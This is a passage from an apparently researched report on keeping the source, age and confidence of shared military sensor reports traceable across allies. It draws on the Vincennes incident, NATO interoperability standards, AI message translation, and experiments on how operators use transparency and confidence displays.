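- 06:54: *Vincennes* fires two missiles at track 4131.

Flight 655 climbed the whole time. It was at nearly 13,000 feet and flying at 385 knots when the ship fired the first missile. But in the last minute or so, the captain heard that the airliner was descending, and the ship later reported that it had been at 7,800 feet, flying at 445 knots and descending.

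In *The Fog of War*, a later account, Cox (2018), the director of the US Navy's history office, explains this by the track numbers. In his version, the captain asked about 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of a US Navy jet approaching its carrier. The inquiry's timeline records no such exchange. Cox also attributes the reuse of the number to the computer, whereas the inquiry traces it to *Manchester*'s transmission.

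Fogarty preferred other explanations. Under stress, one operator may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, or he may have read out ranges that others mistook for altitudes. The 7,800 feet matched the falling airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit. The inquiry also concluded that no track crossover had occurred, because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. This is correct but doesn't rule out Cox's explanation, which requires only that an old track number, 4474, had come to refer to a different aircraft.

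The speeds support Cox, since 445 or 450 knots is close to the distant jet's 448 and far from the airliner's 385. The timing fits less well. The cruiser's system had dropped 4474 by about 06:53:45, forty seconds after the operator selected it, and the inquiry puts the start of the false altitude reports at around the same time. However, one operator recalled the aircraft descending earlier, when it was 20 to 25 miles away. A Naval Postgraduate School paper, *The Vicennes incident* [sic], uses the inquiry's data to examine the mix-up as one possible explanation. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic analysis of complex dynamic systems*, focuses on organisational factors instead of stress. It seems plausible that the mix-up contributed, but the evidence does not establish that it was the cause.

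Another identity error is better documented. An operator's transponder display stayed pointed at the Bandar Abbas airfield for almost 90 seconds after the airliner had left. It probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground, which he attached to the airliner. The ship's displays then labeled the airliner an Iranian F-14, and correct track numbers would not have removed that label.

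Other people then appeared to confirm the errors. In his endorsement of Fogarty's report, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that three other crew members had supported the claim of a descent, but it was not clear that they had reached it independently. He doubted that the altitude had decided the matter. When *Vincennes* told the carrier *Forrestal* that 4131 was an F-14, the carrier replied that it held the track. Its early-warning aircraft had no sensor contact with the airliner and showed only the track supplied by the network, so the reply may have just repeated shared data, like C's copy of the boat report.

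The captain of *Sides* disagreed with the cruiser *Vincennes* and judged the aircraft to be an airliner, partly because it was climbing steadily and emitting no fighter radar signals. According to Cox, he didn't tell *Vincennes* because he assumed its crew had better information.

Link 16 has more than 524,000 track numbers and Link 11 has about 4,000, so accidental reuse is less likely on Link 16. SAPIENT's unique 26-character identifiers should make it rarer still. But crews won't read those aloud in a battle, so they will keep using short numbers, and some will use one that has just changed. A tool can guard against this by keeping a retired number out of use for the rest of the operation and showing it beside its replacement. An operator who asked for 4474 would then see that it had become 4131, along with the altitude of the right aircraft.

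## Agreeing on control, release and translation among allies

A message can identify a report's source only if the ally that owns the source allows it. Nations A and B therefore have to agree on who may point the camera on B's aircraft and how much B will reveal about it. If their systems use different formats, they also need a converter that both nations trust.

### What an operator can check at each level of control

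STANAG 4586 is NATO's standard for connecting drones to control stations that other nations or companies have built. The draft third edition defines five levels of interoperability, which describe a user's access to the drone. The last column applies these levels to B's report of an armed boat.

| Level | Access to the drone | What nation A's crew could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receives sensor data and its metadata indirectly | Whether the picture shows a gun, but not whether a relay altered or delayed it |
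| 2 | Receives sensor data directly | Whether B's camera can see the boat now |
| 3 | Controls or monitors the payload, such as a camera | Whether the "gun" still looks like one when the camera zooms in |
| 4 | Controls or monitors the drone in flight | Whether it looks like a gun from another side |
| 5 | Controls or monitors launch and recovery | Whether the lens is dirty, if the drone lands on A's ship |

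The levels are independent, so a crew may be able to fly the drone but not turn its camera. A crew that can only monitor the camera has to ask B to move it. Level 2 is also a weaker guarantee than it seems, because two systems can both reach it while using different formats for sensor data.

When a label is doubtful, moving from level 2 to level 3 probably helps most, because the crew can get a better image instead of looking again at the same one. The new image comes from the same camera through the same haze, so it isn't fully independent evidence. B's classifier may repeat its mistake on the new image, so a person should look at it.

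NATO writes that compliance with the standard "enables, but does not achieve full interoperability". The standard doesn't cover the operators' proficiency. Levels 3 to 5 also depend on an operating concept that lets someone outside the drone's own unit control it, which the allies have to supply themselves. A helicopter crew with one minute and no prior agreement with B may have level 3 equipment but only level 1 access. The crew doesn't learn how often B's classifier is right at any level.

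### STANAG 4817 and vehicles in every domain

STANAG 4817 extends common control to uncrewed vehicles on land, at sea and in the air. *Technical Demonstration and Interoperability* (2026), by NATO's maritime research centre, CMRE, gives the standard's full title as "Interoperable Command and Control (C2) of Multi-Domain Unmanned Platform Control Systems".

The standard began as an architecture for high-level command of maritime vehicles and later expanded to cover tasking individual vehicles and receiving their reports, according to Janes' *STANAG 4817 completes NATO’s MUS jigsaw* (2025). It now combines a common reference architecture with standard interfaces at several layers of command, so in principle a headquarters and a vehicle's control station can exchange tasks and contacts without a special connection for each type of vehicle.

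NATO tried this at sea in June 2025 with Task Force X Baltic. The task force used the standard's protocols to send data from uncrewed surface vessels and other vehicles to Mainsail, a tool that uses AI to look for unusual behaviour around critical undersea infrastructure. In September 2025, during the REPMUS and Dynamic Messenger exercises off Portugal, CMRE connected more than 200 platforms and sensors and processed several thousand messages a minute.

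These trials are good evidence that the standard can feed a large common picture, but not that it provides traceability. Janes describes common formats for positions and contacts, though neither account mentions provenance or confidence. The standard may well have fields for both, but a buyer should check its text before relying on them.

If 3,000 messages a minute each carried the 300-byte provenance record described earlier, the records would add 120 kilobits per second. A surface network could probably handle that, but an acoustic link to an underwater vehicle often carries only a few kilobits per second. Underwater vehicles therefore most need a short record.

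In October 2025, Janes described STANAG 4817 as in the final stages of development before possible ratification. In its 2026 account, CMRE calls the exercise connections compliant with the standard but doesn't say that the allies have ratified it. Public evidence therefore doesn't establish the standard's status in late 2026, and contracts that require it should specify the draft or edition.

### Preparing for allied combat aircraft

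The US Air Force relies mainly on government reference architectures to connect its collaborative combat aircraft with allied designs. These are sets of technical rules that the government owns and suppliers build to. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* (2026) announced the publication of two in July. The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) covers the software that flies the mission, and the Agile Mission Suite architecture covers the integration of mission systems across aircraft.

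A-GRA defines the interfaces between an aircraft and its autonomy software, so the Air Force can buy the two separately (Taylor, 2025, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*). By February 2026, software from Collins Aerospace and Shield AI had begun semi-autonomous flight tests on the YFQ-42 and YFQ-44 (Edwards, 2026, *Air Force Integrates A-GRA Across Multiple CCA Platforms*). Executive Gov, citing Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that a YFQ-44A later switched from Shield AI's software to Anduril's during a single flight.

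An ally could use the same interfaces to let American pilots direct its aircraft, or to run its own software on an American one. But software that can change in flight makes a report harder to trace. If the software that labels boats changes, two reports made ten minutes apart by the same aircraft may have different error rates. The record must therefore identify the software version running when the sensor made the observation, and testers must calibrate each version separately.

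The sensor data may also come from more than one aircraft. General Atomics and Tactical Air Support fused passive sensor data from a crewed F-5 and an uncrewed aircraft using Air Force open standards, according to AirPro News' *GA-ASI and Tactical Air Support Validate CCA Open Architecture* (2026). Passive sensors transmit nothing and, like the cameras in the boat example, measure distance poorly, so the target's position can depend on where the lines of sight from two aircraft cross. A record that names only one aircraft would then be wrong, and an error in either aircraft's own position would shift the target's calculated position.

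General David Allvin, then Air Force chief of staff, argued that allies could both share and protect data through a common architecture. In Aviation Week's *USAF Sees Secure Cooperation With International CCA Programs*, he acknowledged that there is always risk but pointed to multi-level security, which lets users with different permissions work on one system. This requires a record of who may see each piece of data.

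### Labels that travel with the data

STANAG 4774 defines a format for confidentiality labels. A label identifies the security policy it follows, the classification, and any limits on who may receive the data. STANAG 4778 defines how to bind the label to the data. If the binding includes a digital signature, a receiver can detect a later change to either. Software at the edge of a network can use the label to release or block the data. A sender can also label parts of a report separately, for example to release a boat's position and withhold the type of camera.

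Nations sometimes restrict how data is used as well as who receives it. A speaker quoted by AFCEA said NATO builds national restrictions into its Maven system, such as tagging an image "not for targeting". Software can enforce such rules, so allies don't have to rely on staff not to forward an email.

The restriction also has to apply to anything the tool derives from the image. Suppose B tags its image of the boat "not for targeting" and A's tool has already fused B's report into the track. If the track inherits the tag, A's staff can't use it for targeting, even though A's own crew saw the boat. If the tool removes B's contribution instead, the probability that the boat is armed falls from 80% to 50%, and the north-south position error rises from 28 m to 100 m. Either choice respects B's condition, but the tool can remove B's contribution only if it has kept a record of what came from B,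 and labels can restrict that provenance record too.

Release decisions can be slow when people make them case by case. Air University's *Converging Allies and Partner Data into the DAF Data Fabric* summarises a 2025 thesis by Major Costinel-Viorel Dobre, who found that outdated sharing protocols and overclassification, including "No Foreign Nationals" markings, delayed vital communications and responses to cyber incidents by 24 to 48 hours. Dobre studied cooperation in space and cyberspace, so the figure may not apply to tactical reports. Even so, a boat at 30 knots can travel 720 nautical miles in 24 hours. For a report like B's, the nations have to settle the release rules before the operation and let software apply them.

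### Sharing a conclusion without its source

Following an old practice, B may be willing to tell A that the boat is armed but not how it knows. NATO's STANAG 4586 draft defines fusion as blending information into a coherent picture, in which the origin of the individual items "should then no longer be apparent". This protects sources but conflicts with the traceability principle that NATO adopted in 2021. A programme that copied the definition into a contract might receive a tool designed to discard provenance.

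There are several compromises between full disclosure and none.

| What B sends with its conclusion | What A gains | What the allies give up |
|---|---|---|
| Full source record | A can count observations and question the sensor | B's secrecy |
| Masked identifier, new for each observation | A can recognise copies | A can't tell which source is often wrong |
| Masked identifier, new each day | A can also notice a source that repeats an error that day | Anyone who sees the reports can estimate how many sources B used that day |
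| Masked identifier and a weight for the evidence | A can calculate a probability | B reveals how good the source is, and A can't verify it |
| Count of independent observations from a trusted intermediary | A avoids double counting without seeing any identifiers | Both nations depend on the intermediary |
| Nothing | A can treat the report as a possible copy | Some genuine evidence |

A masked identifier must not contain a clue to its origin. Suppose B makes one by running the aircraft's number and the observation time through a public scrambling formula. If B has 1,000 aircraft, there are only about 86 million combinations of aircraft and second in a day, and a computer can quickly try them all to find the one that matches. A random number avoids this problem, as long as every relay copies it.

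If B's report and C's copy carry the same random number, A also learns that B and C exchange data, which they may prefer to hide. The number won't show that two separate observations went through the same classifier, so B would need a second masked code for the software. Without that code, A would treat the observations as independent and overstate the probability, as in the earlier example of a shared classifier.

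B's sensor reports "armed" for 80% of armed boats and 20% of unarmed ones, so an "armed" report is four times as likely if the boat is armed. B can send this weight of four without revealing either rate. After the crew's sighting, the odds that the boat is armed are even. A multiplies them by four to get odds of four to one, or a probability of 80%, the same result as before. Without a masked identifier, A might multiply by four again for C's copy of the report.

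A has to take B's weight on trust. isstracker.pl's *NATO governance policies need updating* quotes an argument that NATO analysts must understand an AI model's training data, assumptions and confidence threshold. A single number conveys none of these. For instance, B might have measured its weight in clear weather, and A could not tell this from the number. The allies could reduce this risk by testing their classifiers on a shared set of images and releasing only the resulting weights and the conditions in which those weights apply.

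If B sends nothing, it is safest for A to treat C's report as a possible copy and stay at 80%. That is right in the boat example, but if C's vessel had seen the boat with an independent sensor, A would miss evidence that supports 94%. For most tactical reports, the best compromise is probably to send a new masked identifier for each observation, with the observation time and a weight. B gives up little secrecy, and A avoids the worst arithmetic error, which is counting the same observation twice.

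### Standards, a single platform or translation

Labels and masked identifiers are useful only if every system that handles them preserves them. At NATO's 2026 summit in Ankara, the allies pledged to make a range of planned capabilities interoperable, including drones, a warfighting cloud and AI models. *NATO’s digital arsenal*, from the European think tank ECFR, welcomes the aim but warns that whoever defines the common standards will control how allies operate and upgrade their forces.

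Allies will soon need to agree on control, release and translation. NATO planned to pass targeting data between at least two member states in central and eastern Europe by the end of 2026, according to Rozouvan's *NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test*.

The best argument for an agreed standard is that every nation can read the definitions and every manufacturer can build to them, so "time observed" means the same thing in each system. A standard also reduces the work of connecting systems. Engineers would need converters for 435 pairs to connect 30 different systems directly, but only 30 converters with a common format. NATO Allied Command Transformation coordinates such specifications and tests national systems against one another at the CWIX exercise.

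Standards take years and often leave nations free to skip parts. Allies may implement STANAG 4586 "in whole or in part", for example. A buyer with enough money can speed up adoption. In March 2026, the United States and Britain signed a declaration of intent to establish common data standards for counter-drone systems. A US task force will require the new standard for every system that enters its marketplace, which already listed over 1,600 systems and components (Collins, 2026, *Pentagon, UK MOD to Establish Common Data Standards for Counter-Drone Technologies*). The US Army secretary also planned to extend the effort to five more nations. The marketplace requirement would give manufacturers a commercial reason to comply without waiting for all 32 allies. However, it would help traceability only if the standard makes the source and observation time mandatory.

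The Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice?* recommends that NATO mandate interoperability standards for all new intelligence and surveillance purchases by 2029. It would combine these standards with shared cloud infrastructure in which each ally keeps ownership of its data.

If all the allies use one supplier's platform, a report need not change format between the sensor and the recommendation. The platform can keep one provenance graph, enforce one set of labels, and correct every track that depends on a withdrawn report. It can also be available sooner, as NATO's Maven system already is. ECFR cites Delta, Ukraine's command system, which connects sensors, weapons and units across the armed forces, whoever made them. But Delta is Ukraine's own system, so its success supports using a single architecture more than it supports relying on a foreign supplier.

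ECFR worries about dependence on American software. European drone manufacturers told ECFR that the US Air Force had not disclosed the source code for substantial parts of its reference architecture. US export rules cover some elements of the architecture, which could restrict foreign sales of European systems built around those elements. ECFR cites a precedent from Ukraine, which initially could not use British and French cruise missiles against targets inside Russia because the mission-planning software and data required Washington's approval.

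The Air Force says it has published its architectures openly. It announced the release on 28 July 2026, and ECFR held its interviews in May and July, so the release may have answered some of the interviewees' complaints. But manufacturers use published interface rules to connect their systems, and those rules don't necessarily include the code behind the interface. An ally without that code would have trouble finding out why the software had dropped a source from a record.

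Keeping the data, servers and data centre in-house protects the data but doesn't give the user the right or the ability to change the software, though one speaker quoted by AFCEA regards it as "full sovereignty". ECFR proposes opening the source code to all participating governments and having an independent multinational authority certify and distribute it. If Washington refused, ECFR would have Europe and its closest partners build their own architecture, which it concedes would be expensive. A separate architecture would also add a boundary for reports to cross.

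**AI translation.** Shephard Media's *NATO looks for answers to overcome standards hurdles and improve procurement* reports that NATO attempted to show at FUSE (Federated Unified Sensing and Effects) how AI could connect different command systems as an alternative to STANAGs. FUSE was the public end of nearly two weeks of experiments in Latvia in October 2026. More than 30 countries and 100 companies took part in the event, according to IBTimes UK's *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting*.

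The case for translation is strong where equipment is old or changes quickly. Each nation keeps its own system without rewriting it, and no single supplier owns the picture. Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, chair of NATO's Military Committee, said at FUSE that Ukraine had shown adaptation cycles to be "measured in weeks, not years", according to The Brussels Times' *NATO eyes rapid tech integration as testing in Latvia targets drone threats*. A standard that takes five years to agree could describe equipment no longer in use.

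STANAG 4586 already allows for conversion modules that translate between its standard interface and incompatible command systems. AI might make these modules quicker to produce, but engineers can sometimes work quickly without it. In a four-day experiment in Romania, US and allied forces combined data from three manufacturers' radars into one air picture without modifying the equipment, according to UA.News' *NATO develops data network for striking targets on eastern flank*. The article, which relays a Breaking Defense report, does not attribute the result to AI.

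FUSE was an experiment, and NATO has said its next step is to assess the findings. It is too early to treat the demonstration as proof that AI can replace standards.

### What an AI translator does to traceability

Cazalet (2026) reports in *Destroying 9 million drones a year* that Lieutenant General Marcus Annibale of Allied Command Transformation said the targeting work shown at FUSE would give commanders "timely, trusted, and traceable options". Whether an AI translator is compatible with that promise depends largely on when the AI runs.

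An AI model can write a message converter in advance, which engineers then review, test and freeze. The frozen converter is ordinary software that treats the same message the same way every time, and an investigator can run it again years later. A model can instead translate each message as it arrives. This handles unexpected formats better, but updating the model may change the results.

On a network carrying 3,000 messages a minute, a live translator that gets 99.9% of them right still produces three wrong messages a minute. A fault in a frozen converter could corrupt many more, but testers are more likely to find it because it recurs whenever the same conditions do.

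The most dangerous errors probably occur where one format has a field that the other lacks. Suppose A's system requires an observation time, but C's message gives only the time C sent it, 18:09:40. A translator that fills every field may enter 18:09:40 as the observation time. At 18:10:00, B's three-minute-old observation then appears to be 20 seconds old. Confidence can change in a similar way. If B's 70% passes through a format that can record only "suspect", a second translator may have to convert that back to a percentage and enter 90%. The resulting message is valid, and the officer has no reason to doubt the figure.

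Ordinary software, not the model, should copy identifiers, times, numbers and security labels. The model can match vocabulary, such as two nations' names for types of boat. Where the original gives no value, the translator should leave the field blank or mark it as unknown, even if the receiving system has to change. The provenance record should list the translation as a processing step, with the translator's version and a link to the original message.

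Translation also invalidates a digital signature, because the signature covers the exact data that B sent. The translator can sign the new version, but A then has to trust whoever runs the translator as well as B. Keeping the original lets A check B's signature later. The translator has to read whatever it translates, so both nations must clear it for their data. If it mistranslates a label, it could reveal the source that B was trying to mask.

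A useful test is to translate a message into A's format and back, then compare the result with the original. This would catch a lost identifier or a changed time, but not an error that the return translation reverses, such as reading nautical miles as kilometres and then kilometres as nautical miles. Testers therefore also need messages with known correct translations. For the boat, they should send the crew's report, B's report and C's copy through the translator and confirm that A's tool still counts two observations, the newer one 40 seconds old.

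A translator could also improve traceability in older systems. Every message passes through it, so it can record the sender and arrival time, much as the service attached to IMPACT's message hub did. It can also give two identical reports a common identifier. But if C's system has already rewritten B's report and removed the link to it, any link the translator adds between the two is a guess and should be labelled as the translator's.

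## Showing sources and confidence to the operator

Nation A's tool now has two observations of the boat, a report it has identified as a copy, and an 80% probability that the boat is armed. It also has a record of times, software versions and relays that nobody could read in the staff officer's one minute. The designer must decide how much of this to show, and when. Experiments give some guidance, though most used simulated vehicles. Their results conflict on whether showing more helps operators catch the tool's mistakes.

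### Three levels of transparency

Many military experiments use a model that *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed for the US Army Research Laboratory. The model adapts Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. It applies these steps to what an operator needs to know about an "agent", meaning software that plans or recommends.

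- Level 1 shows what the system is doing: its state, its goal and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 shows why: its reasoning and the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 shows what it expects to happen and how uncertain that is.

For the boat, level 1 is the track and the recommendation to send the helicopter closer. Level 2 is the pair of reports behind the recommendation. Level 3 could include what a closer look might change. If a third independent look were as accurate as the first two, an "armed" report would raise the probability to 94%, and an "unarmed" report would lower it to 50%. An officer who would act the same way at 50% and 94% has little reason to send the helicopter.

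The model has no separate place for a report's origin, probably because its designers were thinking of planning agents. In a fusion tool, the sources fit best at level 2 because they are the reasons for the conclusion.

Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome, not all three levels. They don't expect transparency to always raise trust, because an operator who learns that a system is unreliable should trust it less. The better measures are how often operators accept the system's recommendation when it is right (correct acceptance) and reject it when it is wrong (correct rejection).

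### Experiments with several uncrewed vehicles

The most encouraging results come from *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Participants directed a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles, and for each mission an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Every participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The recommended plan was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

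*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, gives the rates for the second and third displays and their gains over the first. The first row below is calculated from those gains, and the last column from the five-to-three ratio of right to wrong recommendations.

| Display | Correct acceptance | Correct rejection | Right choices overall |
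|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

An operator who always followed the agent would have been right 63% of the time. Showing the agent's reasons made operators better at accepting its correct advice and rejecting its wrong advice. Also showing its uncertainty made little difference to correct acceptance but raised correct rejection by another 14 points. Neither response time nor workload increased.

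These gains are large, but the test conditions favored the display. The information supporting the recommendations was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, which can't be guaranteed with a real tool. Each participant also saw only three wrong recommendations per display, so the average rejection rates depend on few decisions per person.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency* (Stowers and others, 2016) tested a related interface. Participants performed better when the interface showed uncertainty, but they seemed to find it less usable. Bhaskara notes that the results were reported without the statistics needed to judge them. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) used a base-defence task in which an agent helped participants manage a team of vehicles. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore,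 Strickland and Loft, 2024) counts the 2020 study among those in which transparency made operators more accurate without slowing them down or adding to their workload.

Showing operators the age of a report can make an explanation less useful. In an experiment by Julia Wright and others, which Bhaskara reviews, participants guided a convoy while an agent recommended changes of route. When the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations. That gain disappeared when the display also gave the time of the fog report. Wright and others thought the extra detail had created ambiguity. The time may not have helped because participants had to work out for themselves whether fog reported an hour ago still mattered.

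The age of the newest observation matters too much in the boat example to leave out, but the display can make it easier to interpret. A circle around the boat could show how far it may have travelled since that observation. At 30 knots, this is about 620 m after 40 seconds.

Bhaskara and others ran a 2021 experiment on managing several uncrewed vehicles. According to a summary by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, more transparency led participants to agree with the automation more often, reject fewer wrong recommendations and become worse at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones.

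Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's own experiment helps explain the conflict. They had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles in 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per mission. An automated "Recommender" was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the display showed how the Recommender weighted travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. In the other half, the display also showed the Recommender's calculations, including every weather or terrain factor it had considered and the factor's effect on each vehicle.

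The fuller display clearly increased correct acceptance, made correct decisions faster and slightly reduced workload. It had no measurable effect on correct rejection, although the screen showed evidence of each mistake. For example, if the Recommender had missed a patch of rain, its chart lacked the rain symbol. Participants became better overall at distinguishing right recommendations from wrong ones, but only because they rejected fewer right ones.

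Transparency seems to add little time or workload. Of the three early studies in Bhaskara's review that measured response time, only one found an increase, with participants spending longer at each checkpoint of a route. None of the three that measured workload found a difference. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite reviews from 2020, 2022 and 2023 that associate transparency with more accurate use and no increase in time or workload. Their participants had no other task to do at the same time, though. A fuller display may well add more time or workload for a pilot who is also flying an aircraft and listening to a radio.

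### When an explanation persuades without informing

An explanation helps an operator judge whether a tool is right only if it tends to look different when the tool is wrong. Suppose the boat classifier highlights the pixels that led it to the label "armed". It would highlight the object whether it was a gun or a fishing rod on a mount, and in a blurred image the two look much the same. Seeing the highlight may make the officer surer of the label without helping them tell whether it is right.

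Persuasion of this kind can look like success in a trial. Suppose a tool is right in 75 cases out of 100, and operators accept 80% of its right recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones. They make 75 correct choices. An explanation then makes them 10 percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation, right or wrong, and their score rises to 80. They are no better at spotting errors, but accepting more recommendations raises the score when the tool is usually right. With a tool that is right half the time, the same explanation would leave the score unchanged at 70. A buyer should therefore ask how often operators accept right recommendations and, separately, how often they reject wrong ones.

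Explanations can also lead people to check less. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), participants could verify the automation's advice with a calculator, at a financial penalty. With a more transparent display, they verified less and decided faster, but their decisions were no more accurate. The paper counts the reduced checking as a benefit, which is reasonable if the explanation let participants check the advice as well as the calculator would have. In the case of the boat, an officer might similarly read a good explanation and not open the record that shows C's report is a copy.

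One way to make explanations more faithful is to take them directly from the rules that made the decision. *Enhancing Trust in Human-AI Interaction Through Explainable Decision Support Systems* (Özcan, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for drone swarms at DLR, the German Aerospace Center. The system would use fuzzy logic, which turns measurements into degrees of membership in categories that people use. A battery at 70%, for instance, might count partly as "sufficient" and partly as "limited". Experts would write the rules, such as postponing a low-priority task when the risk is high. If a drone failed or the weather changed, the system would reassign drones and give the operator the rule behind the change.

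Reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and feedback, would tune the numbers in the rules without changing their structure. The wording stays readable, but its meaning can change. If training raises the level at which a battery counts as "limited" from 30% to 50%, the same word in an explanation will describe a different condition. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could make the system less intuitive. A display could avoid most of this problem by showing the measurement beside the word, as in "limited (45%)".

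Özcan and colleagues' work is still a proposal. They plan simulations with operators of varying experience and expect better awareness, more trust and better decisions. More trust would be good only if the system warranted it. The subject seems new, since only 8 of the 127 publications in their literature search specifically examined explainable decision-making for drone swarms.

### Experiments on showing confidence

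McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested pilots who used a decision aid to deal with ice on their aircraft. Some pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. Others had a graph of its current confidence, which changed from case to case. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, the pilots with the graph were less likely to follow the aid when it was wrong, but many of them simply rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

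Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested confidence as well as transparency. About half of their students saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had learned in training that these terms meant 90% and 60%. When confidence was high, these students accepted more right recommendations but rejected fewer wrong ones, and when it was low they did the reverse. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so they did no better overall than the students who weren't shown confidence.

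The two results differ partly because low confidence meant different things. McGuirl and Sarter's aid was right in only 25% of its low-confidence cases, so with two options, anyone who always did the opposite would be right 75% of the time. The Recommender was right in 60% of its low-confidence cases, so doing the opposite would be right only 40% of the time. Confidence information is easiest to use when it separates advice worth following from advice worth rejecting. When even low-confidence advice is better than a guess, the operator needs other evidence to decide which advice to reject.

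Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft did not find that the fuller display was especially useful when the Recommender's confidence was low. They had hoped that low confidence would prompt students to study the Recommender's reasoning more closely. A low percentage may make operators more suspicious without helping them find the fault.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Bartlett and McCarley had participants judge whether blue or orange dots dominated an image, with an aid that stated its certainty as a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39:1. None of these formats improved how participants used the aid. Wiczorek and Manzey found benefits from alarms with graded warnings, such as "potentially too high" between "ok" and "too high". Their participants were also doing a second task, and Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft suggest that busy people may depend more on a confidence signal because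 they have less time to check.

A tool can also disclose its general reliability instead of giving a figure for each case. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied this approach in 2009 for combat identification aids, which help soldiers avoid firing on their own side. Such an aid typically sends a signal to a transponder and reports "friend" if it gets the right reply, or "unknown" if it doesn't. "Unknown" can mean an enemy or a friend with broken equipment.

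How a soldier should treat a target marked "unknown" depends on how often the aid fails to recognise friends. Suppose 50 friends and 50 enemies are in view. If the aid recognises 90% of friends, it marks the other 5 and all 50 enemies as "unknown", so 9% of the unknowns are friends. If it recognises only 60%, 29% of the unknowns are friends. The display shows the same word in both cases, so a soldier who doesn't know the recognition rate can't judge the risk of shooting a friend. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Neyedli and others (2009) in which people relied on automation more appropriately when the interface showed its reliability. That supports showing soldiers the recognition rate, provided it was measured in conditions like those they are facing.

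### Numbers, words, ranges and other forms

Confidence can take several forms on a display, and each has a weakness that the boat example exposes.

| Form | On the boat display | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 80% armed | Testers can compare it with outcomes | Small steps near 100% hide large changes in risk |
| Words | "Likely armed" | Easy to say over a radio | Under ICD 203, 80% is both the top of "likely" and the bottom of "very likely" |
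| Range | 46–94% armed | Shows how the answer varies if 5–50% of local boats are armed | May be too wide to act on |
| Icon | Partly faded weapon symbol | Quick to see | The crew has to learn what each shade means |
| Ranked alternatives | 1. Armed; 2. Unarmed | Keeps the other possibility in view | The order is the same at 51% and 99% |
| Withheld recommendation | No advice below a set confidence | Nobody can follow weak advice | The operator also loses weak advice that is right |

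Chen and colleagues find the literature far from clear on how best to show uncertainty, but they lean towards ranges and graphics because numerical probabilities confuse people. A rise from 95% to 99% looks slight, while the same change in odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks fivefold. In one study they cite, people betting on basketball sometimes made worse choices when they assessed probabilities in numbers instead of words. In an air traffic experiment, graphics showing the uncertainty in an aircraft's speed and heading helped more than a single probability. Adding the projected path did not significantly improve accuracy.

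Colour can show how reliable a source is without adding a number. In an experiment by Rovira and others, green, yellow and red showed the reliability of each piece of context, with older information counting as less reliable. When the task was demanding, performance fell less among participants with this display than among those without it. But a symbol can also combine too much information. Chen and colleagues describe an icon that combined five kinds of evidence about risk, and warn that people would need a long time to learn it and could confuse two nearly identical versions.

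Chen and colleagues also recommend describing military outcomes by their chance of success, since people tend to take greater risks when a choice is framed as a loss. This advice suits choices between routes better than decisions about using force. If the fishing crew could be harmed, the officer should see the 20% chance that the boat is unarmed as well as the 80% chance that it is armed. Showing both also makes double counting easier to notice, because a fall from 20% to 6% stands out more than a rise from 80% to 94%.

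Withholding a recommendation is the strictest option. If the Recommender had withheld its advice whenever it was only "somewhat" confident, the remaining advice would have been right 90% of the time. But the students would have had to make half their decisions alone, and this would have helped only if they chose better without the weak advice than with it. The display must also show that a recommendation was deliberately withheld, because an officer who sees none beside the boat could conclude that the tool has assessed it as harmless.

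### A display in three layers

No single form does everything, so the boat display should combine a few of them and put the details in layers. The first layer sits beside the symbol on the map and is always visible:

**Armed: 80% · 2 independent sources · seen 40 s ago**

The word "armed" ties the percentage to one claim, so the officer doesn't mistake it for the accuracy of the position. The circle around the symbol shows how uncertain the position is, and it grows until somebody sees the boat again. This layer shows the tool's conclusion and how uncertain it is, the parts of levels 1 and 3 that an operator most needs under time pressure.

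One action, such as a tap on the symbol, opens the second layer. It shows who saw what and how much each report contributed.

| Reporter | Report | Observed | Effect on "armed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's helicopter crew | Armed | 40 s ago | 20% to 50% |
| B's uncrewed aircraft | Armed, by classifier | 3 min ago | 50% to 80% |
| C's surface vessel | Copy of B's report | No observation of its own | None |

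These are the level 2 reasons, and they pass the test of looking different when something is wrong. An officer who knows that B's classifier does badly in haze can see at once that the figure would be 50% without B's report. Listing C's copy as having no effect is better than hiding it, because an officer who hears C's crew mention the boat on the radio might otherwise assume that a third sighting has been left out.

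The third layer opens on request and holds the full record: B's image, the classifier's version, any human edits or translations, the measured error rates, and the origin of the 20% starting figure. It should distinguish a field that B has withheld from one that nobody recorded, since B can still release the first. An officer with one minute will rarely need this layer, but an analyst with an hour or an investigator after the event will need it.

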